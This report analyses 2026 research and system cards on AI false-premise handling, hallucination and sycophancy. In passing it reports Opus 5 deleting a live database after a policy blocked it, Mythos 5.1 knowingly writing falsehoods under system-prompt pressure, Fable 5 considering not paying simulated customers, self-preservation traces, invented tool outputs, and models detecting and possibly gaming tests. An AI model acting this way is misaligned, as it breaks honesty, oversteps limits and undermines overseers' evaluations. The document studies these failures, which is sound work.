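Many methods for handling false premises have a model list the assumptions in a question, then check each one and use the results to write an answer. Wang and colleagues compared such methods with asking a model the question directly, using both sound questions and questions with false premises. One of their four test sets was CREPE, a 2022 benchmark of questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, about 25% of which contain false premises.

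Across almost all models and settings, the methods that were better at handling false premises were worse on sound questions. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how common false premises are. The researchers classified 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false premises in about 13. They used this share to weight the average scores, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

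overall score = 0.13 · V_F + 0.87 · V_T

V_F is the score on questions with false premises, and V_T is the score on sound ones. A point lost on sound questions outweighs more than six points gained on questions with false premises. Since the largest possible gain is four points, a method that loses more than 0.6 points on sound questions can't produce a net gain. By this measure, simply asking the question was the best method.

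The weak step is checking the assumptions. Even with web search, Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 31% of the true assumptions from Cancer-Myth. Without outside documents, reasoning lowered its acceptance rate from 33% to 22%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the checkers reject premises they cannot verify. This is especially a problem in medicine, because patients' questions often assume things that no public document could confirm, such as that a hospital has already scheduled an operation.

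The weighted score treats all errors as equally serious, which is hard to defend for cancer. A rough estimate, applying the 13% share to the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is that the warning prompt would lead the model to correct about six more false premises per 100 questions and wrongly challenge about 24 more sound ones. The prompt would be worth using only if missing a false premise were at least four times as harmful as a false alarm. That is surely the case for a family that believes lymphoma is untreatable, but a false alarm may be the greater nuisance for someone who asks how to sleep better during chemotherapy.

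These numbers are uncertain. A sample of 100 questions is consistent with a true share from about 8% to 21%, and Wang and colleagues expect a higher share in fields such as medicine, where users know less. Cancer-Myth's questions, both sound and unsound, are also unusually difficult. Still, the calculation suggests that the same level of suspicion won't suit every question. When a model is unsure, it could ask who ruled out treatment. The answer would reveal the mistake in the lymphoma question, and the family of a patient who really can't have treatment could give it in a moment.

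### BullshitBench and its invented questions

Some premises are so confused that there is no fact to look up. *BullshitBench v2*, by Peter Gostev (petergpt), contains 100 nonsensical questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Its 13 techniques for writing them include inventing a plausible framework and applying a real mechanism where it makes no sense. A similar question, invented for this report, is "Which torque setting should a law firm use for its partnership agreements?"

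Three models grade each response as clear pushback, a partial challenge, or acceptance of the nonsense. In spring 2026, Arena, the company where Gostev works, reported clear-pushback rates from 2% to 91%. The table shows some of Arena's results and one that Gostev added in May for a chat version of GPT-5.5. All of these results predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
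| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| GPT-5.5, chat version | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |

Developers' scores differ much more here than on Cancer-Myth, and newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's rate more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.1 (43%) to Sonnet 4.6, but Google's fell from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek V3.2 has more parameters than Qwen 3.5 but did far worse, so size can't explain the ranking. Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject nonsense, which seems right, although we can't tell from Anthropic's results alone which part of the training made the difference.

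In several model families, reasoning lowered the rate of pushback. Arena suggests that training for reasoning rewards a model for solving whatever problem it receives, so extra reasoning goes into constructing an answer. This could also explain why reasoning helped a little in the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues. A claim about health gives the model facts to recall, some of which may contradict the claim, while a torque setting for a contract gives it none.

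Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the benchmark heavily rewards refusing to engage, so the scores reflect a style of response as well as the ability to detect nonsense. The chat version of GPT-5.5, for example, pushed back clearly on 34 of 100 questions and partly challenged another 39. Its users would have received some warning in all 73 cases, but the headline rate counts the partial challenges as failures. The graders also agree on a response only about 80% of the time, and one of them is Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the highest score.

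A larger limitation is that the benchmark contains no sensible questions. A model that rejected every question would score 100%, and Wang and colleagues found that methods for catching false premises often reject sensible questions too. Few people ask nonsensical questions, such as ones about torque settings for contracts, but many ask about real ideas they only half understand, in words that may seem just as odd. Gostev could test whether models wrongly reject such questions by pairing each invented question with a sensible one that uses equally unfamiliar terms.

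## How developers' system cards report these limits in 2026

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its tests, risks and known limits. Anthropic's cards from June, July and September 2026 are each about 190 to 320 pages long and cover subjects from biological weapons to the model's apparent welfare. Only a few pages deal with factual errors, invented information and agreement with false claims.

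Anthropic releases its most capable models in pairs. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that can pass a risky request to a weaker model. Anthropic runs its honesty tests mainly on Mythos, so the results for Mythos 5 also apply to the model behind Fable 5.

Anthropic's newest pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, compares Fable 5.2 with other models on 14 benchmarks, including tests of coding, robotics and protein design. None of them measures hallucination, and the page refers readers to the system card for safety results.

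### Dates in the cards and dates required by law

In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described the training data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text. The description gave no cutoff, although Anthropic listed one elsewhere. The next card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, gave a cutoff of May 2026. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave a cutoff of June 2026.

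The cards give each of these dates in one sentence, and none reports factual accuracy by the date of the event. Readers therefore can't check whether Opus 5 knows as much about spring 2026 as about the year before. Developers could test this with questions like the University of Lodz team's, spread evenly over the weeks before the cutoff. Google's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash at least warns that the model's knowledge of some subjects stops in January 2025, but it does not name those subjects.

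Two laws require developers to publish dates besides the knowledge cutoff. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using the European Commission's template. The template includes the latest date on which the provider obtained training data and the period over which its crawlers collected web pages. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which has an April cutoff, shows data from as late as August.

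California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, covers generative AI systems offered to people in the state. Developers must publish when they collected their datasets and when they first used them in development, and must give notice if they are still collecting data.

Both laws call for the dates when a developer collected the data, but a user needs to know when people wrote it. For example, RedPajama's collection dates would not have shown how many of its Wikipedia articles were old versions. A notice that collection is continuing doesn't mean that the released model is still learning, since the developer may use the new data only to train its successor.

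### Did Fable 5 hallucinate more than Opus 4.8?

For the June card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on four sets of factual questions without web search. Three are in English: Anthropic's own 100Q-Hard, Google's revised version of SimpleQA, and AA-Omniscience. The fourth, Google's ECLeKTic, covers twelve languages. The net score on each is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones.

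Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, gave more wrong answers than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on three of the four sets, so in that sense it does hallucinate more. But its net score was well above Opus 4.8's on all four, because it also gave more right answers. Opus 4.8 had improved on earlier models mainly by declining to answer when it was uncertain.

Opus 5 changed in the same direction. Anthropic reports that the model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and that its hallucination rate was 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 gave 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per hundred questions. That would raise its net score by 5 points, but a user who considers a wrong answer twice as bad as a right answer is good would be slightly worse off.

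Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic gave it a net score of 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5's but within the margin of error.

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 43, or 0.43 on Anthropic's scale, even though the two models share their weights. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic used only the benchmark's public questions, which may have been in the training data. Fable's safeguards or different settings could also have contributed. The independent figure is better for comparing Claude with another company's model.

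### Invented files, tools and conversations

Anthropic distinguishes factual hallucinations from situational ones, which are errors about the model's own circumstances. In the June card, Anthropic tests for situational hallucinations with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but it has no tool for this. The model fails if it makes up an output and leads the user to believe that a tool ran.

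In the other set, the prompt refers to something that isn't there, such as a file the user forgot to attach or an earlier conversation that never happened. The honest response is to ask for the missing material. This set also tests a consequence of fixed weights, since people write "as we agreed last week" to a model that has no record of last week. A model that accepts the premise may invent the agreement.

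The table shows how often each model avoided making something up.

| Model | Unavailable tools | Missing references |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Mythos 5 failed on about 90 of the 500 prompts with missing references, twice as many as Opus 4.8. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic connects it with the factual results, since a model that tends to answer rather than decline gets more facts right but also invents more when the context is missing.

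The failure rates for unavailable tools are probably higher than in everyday use. To make the test hard for later models, Anthropic built it from prompts on which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated.

The September card has no separate test of this kind, but Anthropic's automated behavioural audit includes a measure of "input hallucination", which covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs and earlier messages. In the audit, two investigator models each hold simulated conversations with the model under test across about 2,100 scenarios. The transcripts are scored out of 10 on dozens of behaviours. Mythos 5.1 showed significantly less input hallucination than previous models.

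Anthropic may therefore have corrected much of the June regression. But Mythos 5.1 has no published result on the original 1,000 prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much of it was corrected. The audit's average score also combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, across scenarios that often have nothing to do with missing files. An office worker therefore can't use it to estimate how often the model will invent a summary of a file they forgot to attach.

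### False premises and pressure to agree

Anthropic reports two tests of false premises in the June card. In the first, the model answers a direct question, such as "Does X exist?", and an indirect one that assumes X exists, such as "How is X usually applied?" The score is the share of false premises that the model rejects both times. Opus 4.8 scored highest and Mythos 5 second, ahead of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

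Asking both questions is a good way to separate ignorance from deference. A model that accepts X even when asked directly probably lacks the fact, while one that rejects X directly but accepts it indirectly has the fact but did not use it. Both models fail on the combined score, so it does not distinguish them. The score also counts only false premises, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar term would do well. Some of the methods in the study of patients' questions had this fault.

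In the second test, a user proposes a wrong answer to a science or maths problem, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with pressure to accept it. The score is how often the model still reaches the right answer. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview tied, and both scored higher than the Opus models. Some of that lead may come from their being better at maths, since a model that can't solve the problem will get it wrong whether or not it defers to the user.

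All three cards also report results on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. On the 904 public prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, the decline came from instructions in the system prompt. Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids, after stating in its reasoning that the claim was false and the request was "low-harm".

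This fault differs from gullibility because the model wasn't deceived. The answer could still mislead an application's users, who normally can't see the system prompt the developer wrote.

The audit scores sycophancy separately, defining it as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Mythos 5.1 scored better overall on this measure than earlier models, but it accepted claims of authority it couldn't verify more readily than Opus 5 did, for example when a user claimed to have permission for a harmful action. A single score for agreeableness would have hidden this difference, which fits Kumar and Chopra's finding that deference to sources and agreement with users are partly separate behaviors.

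### Confidence on paper and inside the model

To test overconfidence, Anthropic asks the model for the exact command to operate software it has not seen in training. Without documentation, the model should admit that it doesn't know, and Mythos 5 did so every time. In a second version, the user supplies a colleague's example with a subtle mistake, and the model can look up the documentation. Here Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8, which tended to read the documentation first. Mythos 5 was more likely to run the faulty command and correct itself afterwards.

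By July, Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on the second version. The same card also reports a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. Both results can be right because the test of commands covers only one narrow situation.

Anthropic also looked for unspoken doubts in Opus 5's activations. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at each token into a short English description. In some transcripts where the model invented facts, the descriptions indicated that it internally represented the material as fabricated. In another transcript, the model deleted data from a live database after a policy had blocked it, and the descriptions suggested that it assumed it had the user's approval, although the user had given none.

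If the descriptions are accurate, the model produces some hallucinations despite registering uncertainty, and a developer could train it to act on that uncertainty. But most of the transcripts came from an early version of Opus 5, and Anthropic chose them because monitoring had flagged them. The tool's descriptions are also generated text and can contain errors. The findings show a kind of failure that can occur, but not how common it is.

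In open-ended research, a model can also be overconfident about how original an idea is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November card on an exercise in which people worked with Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic judged the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated the originality of a small variation on existing work. No factual benchmark would catch this error, since everything the model said about the earlier work could be true.

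### Tests that disappear between cards

The table lists the separate tests for these limits in each card.

| Test | Mythos 5, June | Opus 5, July | Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Four sets | AA-Omniscience | AA-Omniscience |
| False premises | Two tests | None | None |
| Missing tools and references | Two sets | None | None |
| Contradicting its own beliefs (MASK) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
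| Overconfidence about commands | Two versions | One version | None |

The table of contents of Anthropic's April card for Mythos Preview also lists sections on false premises and input hallucinations. The number of separate tests fell sharply between June and September, and the dropped tests included the one on which Mythos 5 had done noticeably worse than its predecessors.

A developer has good reasons to change its tests. Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on the command test, so the test could no longer show much improvement. In June, Anthropic added a harder set of scenarios testing whether the model would admit to being an AI, because it considered the existing set mostly too easy. Mythos 5 was honest in 99% of the old scenarios but only 58% of the new ones. The audit, which uses thousands of varied conversations, may also detect problems that a fixed list of prompts misses.

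Those reasons don't explain the missing references, on which Mythos 5 scored 82%, leaving plenty of room to improve. Publishing old and new tests together for one or two releases, as Anthropic did with the questions about being an AI, would preserve the comparison with little extra work, because the prompts already exist.

Even AA-Omniscience differs slightly between cards. The June card describes a set with 42 topics, while the July and September cards describe a public portion with 41. The later cards include results for several older models on the same questions, so comparing models within one of those cards is safer than comparing them across cards.

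### Learning after release and the current date

None of the three cards has a section on whether a model can learn from its users after release. The closest result comes from a task in the July card in which Opus 5 could leave notes for its own later sessions. Anthropic examined the model's activations as it wrote the notes. The descriptions of those activations referred to self-preservation, which Anthropic did not consider alarming in itself. This result does not show whether the notes helped Opus 5 do better the next time, which is what the continual learning benchmarks test.

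The cards also have no section on whether a model accepts the current date. A developer could easily test this by giving a model real news from after its cutoff, with and without the current date in the prompt, and counting how often it treats the news as fake. Gemini 3's failure suggests that the result would be worth publishing.

One possible consequence is that a model acts harmfully after concluding that its situation isn't real. The September card measures this, and Anthropic found it significantly less often in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 than in Mythos 5. The June card gives an example of such reasoning from a test by an outside company, Andon Labs. Fable 5 was running a simulated vending machine business and considered not paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Fable 5 was right that the business was simulated, but Gemini 3 sometimes mistook real requests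 for simulations.

### Comparisons with OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has tested hallucination on real conversations that users had flagged, according to *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz's review of an earlier OpenAI card. These conversations are closer to ordinary use than the obscure facts in AA-Omniscience. But users flag only the problems they notice, so the test would miss the most damaging errors, such as an invented date in a fluent answer that nobody checks.

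A test made from an older model's reported failures also tends to favour its successor. Some of those failures will have happened by chance, so any model that tries the same prompts again will avoid a few of them. Scores from such a test can't be compared with Anthropic's net scores. AA-Omniscience is more useful for comparing companies, and on that test Google's Gemini 4 models had far lower hallucination rates than Claude Fable 5.2.

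*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because the results depend on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It found similar practices at the other two companies. Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, though it had stopped disclosing some details of the leaks.

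People outside Anthropic can repeat only some of the honesty tests. Anyone with access to the model can run AA-Omniscience's public questions, the revised SimpleQA, ECLeKTic and the public part of MASK, but outsiders would need the prompts to repeat 100Q-Hard or the tests of false premises and missing references.

Simula also criticised Anthropic for reporting declines in safety quietly beneath reassuring headlines. For hallucination, the criticism fits the June card, whose executive summary doesn't mention that Mythos 5 gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 or that it invented missing material twice as often. It fits the later cards less well, since the July summary states that Opus 5 hallucinates slightly more than Opus 4.8, and the September summary reports both the extra wrong answers and the lower honesty under pressure.

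### When the model recognises the test

A model that detects that it is being tested might behave more carefully than it would with a customer. Before Opus 5's release, the UK's AI Security Institute showed it pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and asked it which was which. Opus 5 answered correctly 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. Without being asked, it mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of the institute's main scenarios. In the results that Anthropic reprints, the institute warns that a model may act on such a suspicion without mentioning it.

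cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the figures for the newest model. Anthropic had an investigator model with tools for reading activations examine audit transcripts, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that an internal sense of being tested was connected to a definite choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

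In a post, cheema objects that the November card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For these four limits, the effect could go either way. A bare question about an obscure date looks like an exam question. A model that has learned that exams reward guessing may guess more than it would in a chat, while one that associates such questions with tests of honesty may abstain more.

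The June card has a section on suppressing a model's internal representations of being tested. Anthropic could apply the same technique to the factual questions and the prompts with missing attachments, then report how many times the model invented an answer where it had previously abstained.
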